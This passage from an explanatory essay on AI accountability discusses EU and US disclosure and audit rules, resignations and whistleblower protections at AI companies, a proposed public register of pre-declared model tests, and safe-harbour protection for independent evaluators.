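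European rules let regulators ask for technical documents that the public never sees. The public summary of training data describes the main sources, but isn't detailed enough to show whether a model was trained on a particular test. The EU's code of practice also requires developers of the most powerful models to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that the code is voluntary and that Meta and Chinese companies had not signed it when they wrote.

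Illinois's audits could change more, depending on the standard the auditors apply. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have some policy. If auditors check a company only against its own policy, a company with vague promises will pass more easily than one with strict ones.

Federal rules are still only proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed modelling it on the body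 that supervises American stockbrokers. Brundage and colleagues instead want an institution that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their licences.

### People inside the companies

Employees may know which tests a company ran, which it left out and how its unreleased models perform, and some of them speak when they leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* quotes Robinson calling OpenAI's culture "broken" and the company replying that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

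One resignation is weak evidence about a large company. Even at a careful company with 3,000 employees, if each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one warning. Robinson's resignation is stronger evidence than most because the job involved deciding what OpenAI told the public about its tests. But neither "broken" nor OpenAI's reply is specific enough to check. A dated document showing that a manager removed a bad result would be far more informative.

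Disputes over dismissals are even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said a memo he sent to the board about poor security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. Each side had a reason to favor its own account, and OpenAI holds the records that might settle the matter.

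Whistleblower laws protect some employees who speak out while still at a company. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that a benchmark score came from the best of 50 attempts. Other laws might protect the engineer if the score deceived investors, but few people would want to risk a court case over it.

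Contracts can also keep former staff quiet. The Future of Life Institute faults Meta for undermining its whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose paying rewards to insiders who reveal undeclared computing.

### What a public record would contain

Disclosure laws and audits would be more useful for judging capability if developers registered their tests in advance. A public register could work like this:

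1. Before a test, the developer or evaluator records the tasks, the exact model version, the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It can keep sensitive parts sealed behind a hash.
2. By a fixed date, it publishes every result, including failures, crashed runs and tests that it abandoned.
3. It explains any departure from the plan, and states who paid for the test and who could veto publication.
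4. When a test finds a fault, the developer records its response and whether anyone has checked the repair.

Medicine offers some evidence of how much registering outcomes in advance could change reported results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since ordinary care and other things also changed over those years. But it stopped researchers from measuring many outcomes and presenting the best result as the main one.

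A developer could object that its engineers run thousands of small tests a week and can't register them all. A registration rule could apply only to tests that the company cites in public or uses to decide on a release. But a company could then test privately and register only when it expected a good score, as Arena's private testing allows. Preventing this would require an auditor with access to the company's test logs.

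People with no contract with the developer also need to contribute to the record. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes tests by hired outsiders, which it calls second-party, from tests by independent ones. By that definition, many evaluators who test models before release are second parties. Independent researchers bring more kinds of expertise and can respond quickly to a new problem, but they take a legal risk. To check whether a model will help write an attack, they have to ask it to, which may break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close their accounts or sue them.

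Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which draws on experience in software security. They want:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, so that others can reproduce them, with rules on how researchers should behave;
- disclosure programmes at AI companies, with a "safe harbor" that protects researchers who follow the rules;
- a shared system for passing reports on, since a flaw in one company's model may affect others.

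Brundage and colleagues add that a safe harbour should protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. It would not cover anyone who misused sensitive information or ignored the rules on responsible disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written before SB 53 became law, also discussed protection for outside evaluators, but the law protects only employees. Companies can offer protection without a new law by promising in their terms of use not to punish good-faith testing.
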